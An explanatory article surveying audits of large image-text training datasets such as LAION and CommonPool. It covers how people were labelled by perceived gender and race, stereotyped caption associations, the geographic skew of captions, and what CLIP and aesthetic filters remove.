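Image-text pairs rarely record how the people in them identify, so auditors who count people by gender or race have to go by appearance, and they need software to do this for datasets this large. Girrbach and colleagues did so for all 376 million LAION-400M images they could download. Their labels give "perceived" gender and race/ethnicity, meaning what an observer would guess from the picture.

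### Labelling 200 million people

Girrbach and colleagues ran YOLO11, a free object detector, to draw a box around each person in an image. They kept boxes with confidence scores as low as 25% because they preferred some false boxes to missing people. This gave 276.8 million boxes, although the figure in an appendix to the paper is 267.4 million. They then discarded every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because in a test on shrunken photographs, gender labels from software no longer reliably matched those from people below that size. That left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images, so more than a quarter of the dataset's images show someone large enough to label.

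The detector probably did not cause the imbalances described below. It found 95% and 98% of the human-checked boxes in two sets of photographs. It did slightly better on men and White people in one set, and on women and darker-skinned people in the other.

For gender, the team used three vision-language models to label a sample of 3 million boxes as "male", "female", "mixed" (people of both genders in one box) or "unclear". All three models gave the same label to 2.2 million boxes, or 73%. The team then selected 25,000 boxes for each label, mostly from these. Full agreement on "mixed" was rare, so they included some boxes that only two models had labeled that way. They trained a smaller classifier on this set and used it to label all 199.9 million boxes.

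For race and ethnicity, the team used seven categories (Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White) plus "unclear". In an extra step, they searched the captions for country names and ethnic terms, and drew a million boxes for each category from the matching images. They kept a box for the training set only if all three models assigned it the category that the caption suggested. If the caption mentioned India, for example, all three had to label the person South Asian. A third of the candidates for "Black" passed this test, but only 2.7% of those for "Latino".

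### Who appears in the dataset

About 42% of the boxes show men, 35% show women, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Only 17% of the images show both men and women. ImageNet had a similar imbalance. Girrbach and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which 41.6% of the faces in ImageNet's standard subset appeared female. Excluding the mixed and unclear boxes, 45% of those in LAION-400M show women.

The classifier labelled the people in about 28% of the boxes as White, four times as many as the next largest group, Black. Among the boxes that got a race/ethnicity label, at least 56% were labelled White (28 out of at most 50). But the classifier labelled more than half of all boxes "unclear", so the true share showing White people could be anywhere from 28%, if none of the unclear boxes do, to about 80%, if all of them do.

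The 56% is a good estimate only if White people are as common among the unclear boxes as among the rest. Girrbach and colleagues suspect that they are more common, because in tests the classifier wrongly labeled White people "unclear" more often than it did others. But across the full dataset, its scores for "Black" and "unclear" tended to rise together, so it may also have put some Black people in that category. Many of the unclear boxes presumably show someone blurred or seen from behind, or nobody at all, given how readily the detector drew boxes.

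An independent count of faces gives a similar figure. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, sampled about a million links from the English and multilingual parts of Re-LAION-5B. Fewer than half of the links still returned the original image. They ran two free classifiers, FairFace and DeepFace, on the 79,902 faces that measured at least 48 by 48 pixels. Both classified 50% to 60% of the faces as White, though neither has an "unclear" option.

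The two classifiers disagreed on gender. FairFace classified 57% of faces as male in the English part and 61% in the multilingual part, while DeepFace classified more than 70% as male. The sampling margin of error is only half a percentage point, so nearly all of this gap comes from the classifiers. Their developers report error rates of about 6% for FairFace and 2.6% for DeepFace on standard tests. If those rates held here, the results for the same faces could differ by at most 8.6 points, but they differ by at least nine. At least one classifier must therefore do worse on ordinary web images than on its own test. Both classifiers and the LAION-400M audit found more men than women, so the direction of the imbalance is more certain than its size.

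The women in the dataset also tend to be younger than the men. Both classifiers detected more young women and more older men than one would expect if age and gender were unrelated, with the crossover at age 30 for FairFace and 40 for DeepFace. Their results conflict for Black women, who are slightly over-represented according to FairFace and under-represented according to DeepFace.

Girrbach and colleagues also ran their software on Google's Conceptual 12M and found about the same proportions as in LAION, with a somewhat higher share of White people.

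### How far to trust the labels

The gender classifier was right on 97% of held-out boxes, but this test was easy because three other models had already agreed on most of them. The classifier matched human labels 95% of the time on one set of photographs and 90% on another. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the lower figure to mistakes in the human labels, and show examples where the classifier's answer looks more plausible.

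Race/ethnicity is harder, because people disagree about it too. A standard measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two labellers would get by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people sort 100 photographs into "White" and "not White", and each puts 50 in each pile. They would agree on 50 by chance, on average. If they agree on 80, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

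In the audit's human check, kappa was 0.654 between human labellers and 0.638 between people and the classifier, so the classifier agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. Neither level of agreement is very high. If the labellers used all eight labels equally often, a kappa of 0.654 would mean that they gave different answers for about 30% of the images. The check also shows only that the classifier reproduces human guesses. If people and the classifier both label someone Middle Eastern because of a headscarf, they will agree even when the label is wrong.

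The labels for small groups are also less reliable than the test results suggest. The test set had equal numbers from each category. In that test, 92% of the classifier's "Middle Eastern" labels were correct, and it gave that label to 1.1% of the people in the other categories. If 2% of the people in LAION-400M looked Middle Eastern and the error rates stayed the same, the classifier would correctly label 1.8% of all the people as Middle Eastern and wrongly label another 1.1%, so more than a third of its "Middle Eastern" labels would be wrong.

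### Crime words in captions

Girrbach and colleagues next examined which groups appear in images whose captions contain any of 63 words connected with crime, such as "terrorist", "thug", "fraud" and "arrest". They left out images with unclear or mixed labels and calculated a relative change for each group:

relative change = (share of images with crime words / share of all images) − 1

If a group appears in 10% of all images and in 15% of those with crime words, the change is 15/10 − 1, or +50%.

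| Perceived group | Relative change with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

Men are slightly more than half of the people in images that show only one gender, so a rise of 57% brings them to 80% or more. The figures for race/ethnicity are harder to compare because a relative change depends on the group's initial size. A group that starts at 56% cannot rise by more than 79%, whereas a group at 3% could become 33 times as common. White people probably remain the largest group in images with crime words. If the changes are applied to the box shares above, White people would fall from 56% to about 44% and Black people would rise from 14% to about 21%. The Middle Eastern share triples from a low level.

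A person shown in an image may not be a criminal even if the caption contains a crime word. "Homicide" may refer to a victim, "prosecution" to a lawyer, and "assassin" to a character in a film or video game. News photographs from a war or after a bombing probably explain much of the Middle Eastern figure. Girrbach and colleagues removed words that did not clearly point to crime, such as "insane", but kept "battery", which must usually refer to electrical batteries in a dataset full of shop listings.

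Irrelevant captions like these should mostly weaken the result. People who appear beside phone batteries are presumably a fairly ordinary mix, which would pull every group's change towards zero. Words used in a different sense could exaggerate the result, as when "assault" is part of "assault rifle" in pictures of soldiers. For gender, at least, the result doesn't depend on a few odd words. Girrbach and colleagues looked separately at the 59 words that appear at least 100 times, and all but "felony" leaned towards men.

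The race/ethnicity classifier may also label some soldiers as Middle Eastern because of their surroundings. Its "Middle Eastern" training examples came from images whose captions named countries such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen, and many of those are likely to be news pictures. The classifier may therefore have learned to rely on uniforms, weapons or dust, which can appear inside the box around a person. This would inflate the group's association with crime and violence. Comparing the results for plain portraits with those for news photographs would show how much this matters.

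The association can still be harmful, because a model trained on a face paired with the word "terrorist" cannot reliably distinguish a caption about a bomber from one about a survivor of the bombing. The figures are weak evidence that captions call Middle Eastern or Black people criminals, but much better evidence that crime words repeatedly appear alongside their pictures.

### Sentiment and topics

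The audit also scored captions with VADER, a rule-based program that rates how positive or negative a text is. Among non-neutral captions, 33% of those for images of men were negative, compared with 21% for women. Images of Middle Eastern people had the highest share of negative captions, at 40%. Captions for images of White and Southeast Asian people were the most positive on average. The difference between men and women also appeared with a trained classifier.

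Captions for images of women are more positive but also score higher for hate speech, so the positive scores do not show that women are treated better. A pornographic caption that calls a woman beautiful, for example, can count as positive.

Facial expressions follow a similar pattern. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues measured their association with gender using Ducher's Z, a score on which 0 means that two things are unrelated and 1 means that they coincide as often as their frequencies allow. Men and angry expressions scored 0.42, and women and happy expressions scored 0.19. However, the expression classifier was right on only 66% of its test images, and it may have learned to label men's faces as angry more often.

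To find out what else the dataset associates with each group, Girrbach and colleagues had a vision-language model write a description of each of the 199.9 million people. They then trained sparse autoencoders, neural networks that break a text's vector down into a small number of recurring features, and matched those features to a list of 2,392 topics. They ranked the topics for each group by pointwise mutual information:

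PMI(group, topic) = log [P(group and topic) / (P(group) × P(topic))]

If 5% of descriptions are of a certain group and 2% are about cricket, 0.1% would be both by chance. If 0.4% are both, the two occur together four times as often as expected, and the PMI is the logarithm of 4. A PMI of 0 means the two are unrelated. The table lists some of the highest-ranking themes, as the team summarised them.

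| Perceived group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Basketball, football, assault and injury | Gymnastics, poverty and hunger, skin and beauty |
| East Asian | Anime, video games, martial arts | Anime, Chinese culture, dolls |
| Latino | Bullfighting, luxury cars, soccer | Nutrition, women's rights, Lamborghini |
| Middle Eastern | Islam, firearms, the military | Islam, archaeology, data protection |
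| South Asian | Kabaddi, cricket, Bollywood | Indian religions, traditional music, Bollywood |
| Southeast Asian | Buddhism, martial arts, labour | Markets, fruit and vegetables, natural medicine |
| White | Men's health, ice hockey, ageing | Beauty pageants, pregnancy, flowers |

Some of these themes are mistakes. "Gymnastics" for Black women comes from the topics "hoop (rhythmic gymnastics)" and "rings (artistic gymnastics)", but the descriptions more likely mention hoop earrings and finger rings. "Curling", which ranks second for Black women in the full list, is probably about hair. The team caught one such error, in which references to the Indonesian island of Java had linked Southeast Asians to the programming language. They couldn't explain why "volcanic eruption" ranks third for Black women.

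Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge that many of the regional topics follow from their method. They collected training examples by searching captions for country names, so it is unsurprising that cricket and Bollywood go with people the classifier labels South Asian. They are more concerned about what the topics leave out when Middle Easterners appear with guns, and Southeast Asians with markets and manual work. White people get general topics such as health and ageing, which the team interprets as a sign that they are the default in the dataset. This is partly a result of how PMI is calculated. A large group makes up much of the average, so it cannot have a very high PMI with any topic, and its topics will look less distinctive than those of a small group.

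### Earlier counts of occupations

Before this audit, researchers had labelled people only in parts of such datasets. Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) labelled people in part of Google's Conceptual Captions by four demographic attributes for *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*. Girrbach and colleagues used those labels to test the new classifiers. Others counted men and women in particular jobs.

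Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, classified 1.83 million images from LAION-5B showing about 150 occupations. Men were the majority in 86 occupations and women in 64, and only about 5% of the occupations were close to balanced. Women were less common in science and engineering, and more common in the arts and caregiving. But they chose the images by how well they matched a written prompt, so any bias in the matching model could affect the count. They also found that CLIP associates engineering more strongly with pictures of men than with pictures of women, so it may have selected male engineers more readily.

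In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) searched captions in LAION-2B-en for the names of 62 occupations and took 500 random examples of each. They used only images with a single face whose gender CLIP could predict with at least 90% probability. Women made up 25% of the engineers overall, 40% where the caption contained a word that revealed gender, and 10% where it did not.

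This is because people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. The share of the dataset's engineers who are women therefore depends on which captions one counts. Someone who asks an image generator for "an engineer" writes a prompt like the captions in the 10% group.

These counts give each image one gender label. Girrbach and colleagues labelled each person instead, so their labels can also cover group photographs. They later used these labels to test how closely a model's gender bias follows its training data. Friedrich and colleagues and Seshadri and colleagues both consider a dataset unbiased if it has an even gender split. Comparing the images with an even split shows how unbalanced they are, but not whether they exaggerate the imbalance in the actual workforce.

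### Whether to label people by appearance

Many researchers object to this kind of labelling altogether. A photograph shows clothing, hair and features but not how someone identifies, so software that assigns a gender will misgender some people. Using only two gender labels also leaves non-binary people out of the count. Race has no basis in genetics, and its categories inconsistently mix skin colour ("Black" and "White"), geography ("East Asian") and ethnicity ("Latino"). Girrbach and colleagues had to make arbitrary decisions, such as moving Iran from South Asia to the Middle East and dropping Afghanistan from the search terms. Once 200 million labels exist, other researchers may treat them as facts, and a company or government could use them for surveillance.

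Girrbach and colleagues accept nearly all of this, but reply that models learn racial and gender stereotypes anyway, and that nobody can trace these to the training data without labelling the people in it. They report only statistics about groups and make no claim about any individual's identity. They used only two gender labels because appearance seldom reveals that someone is non-binary, and guessing would mean relying on stereotypes of how non-binary people look. Seshadri and colleagues give the same reason for their binary labels.

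Labelling perceived gender is justified when studying what models learn. An image generator learns only from pictures and captions, so perceived gender is more relevant to its behaviour than the identity of the person photographed. The labels can't be used to answer some other questions, such as whether non-binary people are fairly represented, and they could still be misused.

To reduce that risk, the team gives the gender and race/ethnicity labels, and the classifiers that produced them, only to people who request them and accept terms of use that prohibit surveillance, predictive policing, biometric identification and commercial profiling. But the team publishes the written descriptions of all 199.9 million people without this restriction. Many include the words "a man" or "a woman", and one published example mentions "traditional Middle Eastern attire". Anyone could recover many of the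 gender labels with a word search, so the restriction protects the race/ethnicity labels much better than the gender labels.

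## Countries and languages represented

Software classified most of the people it could label in LAION-400M as White, perhaps because most of the pictures come from Europe and North America. LAION's metadata doesn't list each picture's country, so in *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) inferred it from the captions. They searched for 20 common objects, including houses, cars, flags, beaches and wedding dresses, in three datasets with English captions: Re-LAION-2B-en (the English part of Re-LAION-5B's research-safe edition), DataComp-1B and Conceptual 12M. They took up to a million image-caption pairs per object from each dataset.

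### From a caption to a country

Suppose a caption reads "house in Cambridge near Harvard Square". Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash first extracts the place name, "Cambridge". A program then finds the ten closest matches in GeoNames, a database of place names, and lists them with their countries. Cambridge in England and Cambridge in Massachusetts should both be on the list. The model rereads the caption with this list and chooses a country. Here "Harvard Square" points to the United States. If the caption were only "house in Cambridge", the model would have to guess.

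A picture whose caption mentions a house may show the people who live there instead of the house. To remove such pairs, the team asked crowd workers to check about 600 images per object and trained a classifier on their answers. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.88, compared with 0.69 for CLIP without this training.

The team tested the country labels on three sets of text and compared them with simple string matching, which looks for any word in the caption that is also a place name.

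| Test set | String matching: precision / recall | Language model with gazetteer: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| About 57,000 captions with a place name from GeoNames inserted | 0.24 / 0.80 | 0.97 / 0.91 |
| 1,665 Wikipedia sentences about ten countries with low GDP | 0.13 / 0.81 | 0.95 / 0.91 |
| 5,000 real LAION captions, labelled by hand | 0.90 / 0.28 | 0.91 / 0.93 |

The first test favors the new method, because the correct answers come from the same gazetteer that the method consults. The last row best indicates the method's accuracy on the datasets. Gemini alone scored 0.88 and 0.92 there, so the gazetteer adds little.

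String matching's high precision on real captions is odd, because its main fault is mistaking ordinary words, such as "buffalo", for places. The scores may count "no country" as an answer. If so, string matching would miss most of the correct "no country" answers, because it finds false places in many captions that name none, but the "no country" answers it did give would nearly always be right.

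### Which countries appear

The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada account for 48.0% of the captions that name a place, averaged over the 20 objects and the three English datasets. Africa accounts for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. Twelve of the 15 most frequent countries are the same in all three datasets. In Re-LAION-2B-en, the top 15 account for 77.2% of the captions that name a place. The table gives each continent's percentage share.

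| Captions | North America | Europe | Asia | Oceania | Africa | South America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-LAION-2B-en | 42.8 | 30.8 | 16.7 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| DataComp-1B | 33.6 | 39.2 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Conceptual 12M | 36.9 | 28.6 | 22.0 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Re-LAION, Spanish | 18.0 | 40.9 | 11.0 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 26.4 |
| Re-LAION, Greek | 20.2 | 47.4 | 21.6 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
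| Re-LAION, Japanese | 14.7 | 10.3 | 70.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Re-LAION, Hindi | 2.8 | 3.0 | 92.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

These averages depend on the choice of objects. In Re-LAION-2B-en, Europe has 61% of the images of houses, North America has 69% of those of valleys, and Asia has 40% of those of jewellery. The averages also depend on the search terms. North America has 47% of the images found for "apartment", but that search would miss British listings that use the more usual British word, "flat".

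The method also does not count captions that name only a continent or a region such as the Caribbean. If caption writers are more likely to write "Africa" than "Europe" instead of naming a country, Africa's true share is somewhat higher than 3.8%.

The number of captions per country has a correlation of 0.82 with nominal GDP, and Basu and colleagues conclude that wealthier countries appear more often. But in Re-LAION-2B-en the correlation with GDP per person is only 0.22, so the number of captions follows the size of a country's economy more closely than the wealth of its people. The correlation is 0.26 with population and 0.34 with the number of internet users.

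These correlations seem to use the raw numbers rather than countries' ranks. Populous countries usually rank high on most counts, so a rank correlation with population would be higher than 0.26. If the correlations do use raw numbers, much of the 0.82 comes from the United States, which is first in both GDP and captions. For houses, which are mostly European, the correlation with GDP is only 0.28.

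### Captions in other languages

For the four other languages, the team translated up to 100,000 captions per object into English and applied the same method. Pictures with captions in a given language mostly come from places where people speak it. Japan is the most frequent country in Japanese captions, and South America's share is about 15 times as high in Spanish captions as in English ones. Europe has the largest share of Spanish captions, although far more native Spanish speakers live in the Americas. The Hindi figures are the least reliable, since only five of the 20 objects had the required 1,000 captions.

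Adding languages broadens a dataset, but mainly towards places whose languages are already common online. The ten most frequent languages make up 56% of LAION-5B's multilingual part, and Schuhmann and colleagues note that they are largely European and East Asian. This imbalance can make models much less accurate in underrepresented languages. *Babel-ImageNet* (2023) tested image recognition with category names in 92 languages. The larger OpenCLIP model, an open copy of CLIP trained on LAION-5B, was right 77% of the time in English, 32% in Arabic and under 3% in Amharic, the most widely used language of Ethiopia.

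### Captions that name no place

More than half of the English captions in each dataset name no place (55.1% in Re-LAION-2B-en, 57.6% in DataComp-1B and 58.0% in Conceptual 12M). In Re-LAION-2B-en, the share of captions that name no place ranges from 13% for islands to 88% for toilets. The geographic profile of kitchens, bedrooms and living rooms therefore comes from a small minority of the pictures.

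The locations are unlikely to be missing at random. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that people leave out what their readers can take for granted, so people write "green banana" more often than "yellow banana". The researchers searched LAION's captions for phrases such as "right of", checked a sample of the hits by hand, and estimated that only 0.1% of the captions describe where things are in relation to each other. A larger dataset has the same gap, because its captions come from people with the same habits.

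The argument made by Kamath and colleagues extends to place names, although they did not study them. Captions about mechanics state the person's gender more often for women. Similarly, an American shop selling kitchen cabinets to Americans has no reason to mention the United States, while a traveller who photographs a kitchen in Morocco will probably mention Morocco. If writers commonly leave out familiar places, the captions that name a location exaggerate the share of places that writers find unusual, and the datasets are even more American than they appear.

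Could the unlocated pictures reverse the result for Africa? Its 3.7% of the located captions in Re-LAION-2B-en is about 1.7% of all the captions. Africa has about 19% of the world's population. To reach that share of the pictures, it would have to supply about 31% of those with no location:

(19 − 1.7) / 55.1 ≈ 0.31

That is hard to believe for a collection of English captions.

Guessing the country from the picture would avoid the problem, but the tools that Basu and colleagues tried were too inaccurate. The better of two programs identified the right country for 60% of pictures of hills and only 10% of pictures of jewellery.

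### Which benchmark is fair

Whether 3.8% is too low depends on what the share should be. For eight of the objects, Basu and colleagues compared each country's share of the captions with statistics on where those objects exist. They call a country under-represented if its share of the captions is below two thirds (1/1.5) of its real-world share, and over-represented if it is at least 1.5 times its real-world share. A country with 3% of the world's households is therefore under-represented if it has less than 2% of the captions about houses, and over-represented if it has at least 4.5%.

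By this standard, 33.8% of countries are under-represented in Re-LAION-2B-en on average, and 32.4% are over-represented. The United States is consistently over-represented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti are often under-represented. Each country counts equally regardless of population, so Tuvalu affects these percentages as much as China does.

Some of the statistics are poor proxies for how common the objects are in each country. The number of households is a sensible benchmark for houses, and 47.5% of countries fall short of it. For mountains, the team used average elevation, which implies that Lesotho should supply more pictures than the United States. For cars, they cite vehicles per person. Unless they multiplied this by population, it implies that a small rich country should supply as many car pictures as a large one. For jewellery, they used exports, which a few countries dominate,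 and this may explain why 71% of countries count as over-represented. The average of one third is therefore a rough figure.

Whether Africa is underrepresented depends on the benchmark. Its share of captions is a fifth of its share of the world's population, well under half of its share of internet users (roughly a tenth), and slightly more than its share of GDP (just under 3%). South America is underrepresented on all three measures, with about 5% of the people, 6% of the internet users and 4% of the GDP, but only 1.8% of the captions. Language probably explains much of the difference between the two continents, since English is widely used in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa but not in Brazil or Argentina.

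GDP helps explain the imbalance but is a bad standard of fairness, because it would justify showing a model few pictures of poor places. Comparing image counts with the number of internet users helps separate imbalance in the web's content from unequal access to the web. Population is the better benchmark for a model meant to serve everyone, since it gives each person's surroundings equal weight.

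Even a dataset that represented countries in proportion to their populations could contain too few images from small countries. To recognise a house in Tuvalu, a model needs enough varied pictures of houses there, whatever share of the dataset they make up.

### Variety within a country

More pictures of a country do not always bring more variety. Basu and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many clearly different images a collection contains. They compared the CLIP vectors of all N images, put the similarities in an N × N table, divided it by N and calculated its eigenvalues λ, numbers that reflect how the images cluster:

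Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

If 100 images consist of 50 copies of one picture and 50 copies of another, and the two pictures have nothing in common, the two nonzero eigenvalues are both 0.5 and the score is 2. If the split is 90 to 10, the score is about 1.4, because one picture dominates.

In Re-LAION-2B-en, the rank correlation between a country's number of images and their variety, measured by Vendi score, averaged 0.54 across objects, ranging from 0.25 for apartments to 0.93 for valleys. Even this may exaggerate the link, since larger samples tend to get higher Vendi scores. Taking the same number of images from each country would remove that effect. The team also left out countries with 100 images or fewer of an object, so the least represented places are missing.

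Norway has 715 road pictures with a score of 8.8, while Mexico has 274 with a score of 14.0. The Norwegian pictures mostly show roads through mountains and other scenery. The Mexican ones include people and vehicles, and their captions mention police and migrants. Mexico's higher score is not evidence of a fairer portrayal, because it may come from news photographs about crime and migration, which vary more than holiday pictures but show the country more negatively.

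The team also tested whether an image generator reproduces the variety in its training data. They used Stable Diffusion 1.3, which was trained on LAION-2B-en, to make 250 images of each object in each country, with prompts such as "photo of a car in India". The real images were on average 2.7 times as varied as the generated ones. Most generated images resembled a real picture from the same country, but almost no real pictures had a close match among the generated ones. For India, the model drew old and dilapidated cars, although the training pictures showed many kinds of car.

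Some of this gap comes from the prompts. Real captions contain details that lead to different scenes, while a short prompt tends to produce a close-up of the object. The team compared only images with short captions to reduce this effect, but could not rule it out.

More training images also did not make the generated images more varied. Generated images of American kitchens scored 1.7 for variety, with 30,818 real images in the sample, while those of Moroccan kitchens scored 2.5, with 144. Some of the images generated for Moroccan kitchens showed no kitchen, so errors account for part of their variety.

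### Larger and multilingual datasets

In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested whether a bigger dataset would narrow the gaps. They collected 100 billion image-text pairs in all languages and compared a model trained once on all of them with one trained ten times on a random 10 billion. Given ten examples from each country, the first model correctly identified where a household photograph came from 41.7% of the time, compared with 35.9% for the second.

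The larger dataset has the same proportions as the smaller one. Telugu, an Indian language, makes up 0.036% of both, which is 3.6 million pairs in the smaller dataset and 36 million in the larger. Seven less common languages, including Hindi, Bengali and Swahili, together make up 0.8%. When the team raised each to 1%, results in those languages improved considerably, and results in other languages fell only slightly.

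A model that can tell countries apart may still recognise objects better in some countries than in others. With the larger dataset, the largest model's error rate on Dollar Street, a collection of pictures of household objects from homes at different income levels, fell only from 48.6% to 47.4%. Wang and colleagues write that the larger dataset reduces disparities, but the gap between income groups on Dollar Street stayed at about 30 points, shrinking by about a point for two model sizes and growing slightly for the third. Differences between world regions did shrink on GeoDE, a test using pictures of everyday objects from around the world.

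Removing the restriction to English also has an uneven effect. For *MetaCLIP 2*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one model on 13 billion English examples and another on 13 billion from all languages, counting repeats. The second model recognised more of the world's landmarks (65.8% against 52.8%), but scored only slightly higher on GeoDE (94.3% against 93.4%) and the same on Dollar Street (37.2%). Local captions probably help most with things that have a local name, such as a particular temple, and less with things like a stove, which looks different in a poor home but is still called a stove.

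Translation helps only if it adds new pictures to the dataset. In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) translated the non-English captions in a sample of CommonPool into English, so that more of these image-caption pairs passed a quality filter. Accuracy on GeoDE rose by 4.2% on average and by 5.5% for African pictures.

In *WAON*, Sugiura, Kurita and colleagues (2025) further trained a multilingual model on Re-LAION images with their English captions translated into Japanese. Its accuracy on pictures of Japanese culture fell from 87.8% to 76.8%. Training it instead on 155 million image-text pairs from Japanese web pages raised accuracy to 95.1%. The gap persisted when they matched the datasets for size and filtering. They built the test themselves from image searches, so it may favour pictures like those on Japanese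 websites. But a sample of each dataset suggests that the translated data did worse because its pictures were still largely Western.

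## What quality and safety filters keep and remove

Dataset builders use filters to remove mismatched captions, unattractive pictures or pornography, but the filters also change which people and places remain. Translating captions helped in Nguyen and colleagues' test, so their quality filter must have been rejecting many foreign pictures because of the language of their captions.

### CLIP filtering

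CLIP filtering discards pairs whose image and text match poorly. Its effects are hard to measure in LAION's datasets because these contain only the pairs that passed. CommonPool was not filtered this way, so anyone can run the filter on it and see which pairs it removes. *Who's in and who's out?*, an earlier audit by Hong and other researchers, did this with a version of CommonPool that has 12.8 million pairs. The researchers kept the 30% of pairs with the highest similarity scores, which put the cut-off at 0.243 for the version of CLIP they used, and compared how often different kinds of pairs passed.

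| Pairs | Share kept |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 30% |
| English captions | 48% |
| Captions in other languages | about 20% |
| Captions with "woman" or "women" | 61% |
| Pictures of one person whom CLIP associates with men | 28% |
| Pictures of one person whom CLIP associates with women | 25% |
| Pairs from websites classed as unsafe for work | 25% |
| Sexually explicit captions from those websites | 5% |

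The 20% figure for other languages is calculated from the first two rows and the English share of the pool, which was 35.5%. Filtering raised that share to about 57%. OpenAI trained CLIP on English text, so the model gives low scores to captions in other languages. After English, the highest pass rates were for Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese. Web domains from non-Western countries also lost a larger share of their pairs than Western domains. Among English captions alone, this gap was smaller and did not always appear, so language probably explains much of it.

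Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" passed CLIP filtering much less often than captions with other identity words, although the filter does not look for particular words. Pornography may be part of the reason. Díaz and colleagues found sexual topics prominent among LAION-400M captions with such terms, and the CLIP filter removed 95% of the sexually explicit captions that Hong's team identified. Some of the removed captions may be strings of pornographic search terms, while others describe ordinary people, but nobody has separated the two. The auditors also caution that some groups may appear more often on websites with good alt-text, which would change their pass rates even if CLIP had no bias.

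Captions that mention women passed more often than the average English caption, but pictures of women passed less often than pictures of men. A caption that mentions a woman usually describes what is in the picture, which raises its CLIP score, while many other pictures of women have captions that give only a name or a product. In a sample of 100,000 images, Amazon's Rekognition found about 11,000 with exactly one face. The share of these faces it labelled female fell from 41% before filtering to 38% afterwards. Pictures of girls passed more often than pictures of boys, but from the age of 20 upwards, pictures of men passed more often than pictures of women.

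The auditors call this pattern "exclusion amplification", because groups already rare in the pool lost a larger share of their pairs. It fits their results for gender and language but not those for race. The auditors labelled each face by comparing its CLIP vector with the vectors of photographs of people who had stated their own race. By this method, about two thirds of the faces were White, yet White faces passed the filter less often than Black or Latino ones, and only Asian faces passed less often than White ones. The labels come from the same model as the filter, so they show how CLIP groups faces.

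To find sexual material, the team used a service from the internet company Cloudflare to classify the source websites of about 400,000 pairs. CommonPool's builders had already run their safety filters, but 4,104 of these pairs came from sites that Cloudflare classed as unsafe for work, a category that also includes violence and extremism. The CLIP filter kept 1,038 of them. The team then read the captions and found 211 that were sexually explicit, 11 of which the CLIP filter had kept. This implies about 6.8 million explicit captions in all of CommonPool and 350,000 after CLIP filtering. The second estimate is based on only 11 cases, so its 95% range should be about 180,000 to 630,000, and the published range of 250,000 to 450,000 is too narrow. All these figures are minimums, because the team read only English captions and did not look at the pictures.

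The CLIP filter removes most explicit captions but treats pictures from explicit sites much like any others, because a pornographic picture with a bland, accurate caption is a good match. The auditors suggest removing every pair from sites that Cloudflare classes as unsafe, which takes little effort and does not require judging each picture.

The filter also tends to keep pictures that people sell. Stock photo sites had the highest pass rate of any category, 20 percentage points above the next. These sites need accurate captions so that customers can find their pictures. Some of the stock photos were thumbnails without a watermark. Pictures from *The New York Times* and worksheets from Teachers Pay Teachers, where teachers sell their own material, also passed at high rates. The auditors argue that the filter in effect treats such work as more valuable than the rest of the web, which could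 matter when courts assess damages for copyright infringement.

Builders chose this filter because it raises scores on tests such as ImageNet, but those tests don't always show what it removes. *No Filter* (2024) compared a model trained on English pairs with one trained on pairs from around the world with translated captions, after applying a quality filter to both datasets. The model trained on worldwide data did better on landmarks and on household objects from different countries, but worse on ImageNet and MS-COCO. Wang and colleagues warn that quality filters such as CLIP may reduce a dataset's cultural diversity even as they improve its benchmark scores.

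### The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor

LAION built another filter, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, to pick out attractive pictures. It uses an image's CLIP vector, without the caption, to estimate how highly people would rate the picture from 1 to 10. LAION applied it to the English part of LAION-5B and released subsets at several cut-offs. About 1.2 billion images score 4.5 or more, 600 million score 5 or more, and only 625,000 score 6.5 or more. Stability AI trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on these subsets. Midjourney used the 600 million images to refine its model, according to Buschek and Thorp.

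*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traced whose ratings were used to train the predictor. About 60% of the training images came from DPChallenge, an English-language photography contest site, where each photograph had about 210 ratings from members. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, and the 50 most active of them supplied 87% of those ratings. The remaining 6% were pictures with logos and lettering, rated by 18 volunteers. Buschek and Thorp found that, among DPChallenge's 50 most active reviewers, 95% of those who gave a location were in the United States, Canada or Europe.

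LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the predictor alone and chose its design by looking at the results. Schuhmann said in a video that giving the three sets of ratings equal weight was a matter of "subjective taste". The ratings measured different things, because DPChallenge's members judged photographs against a contest theme, such as skyscapes, while the other raters judged each picture by itself. Because the predictor learned only from average ratings, a picture that everyone finds mediocre can have the same target score as one that half the raters love and half hate.

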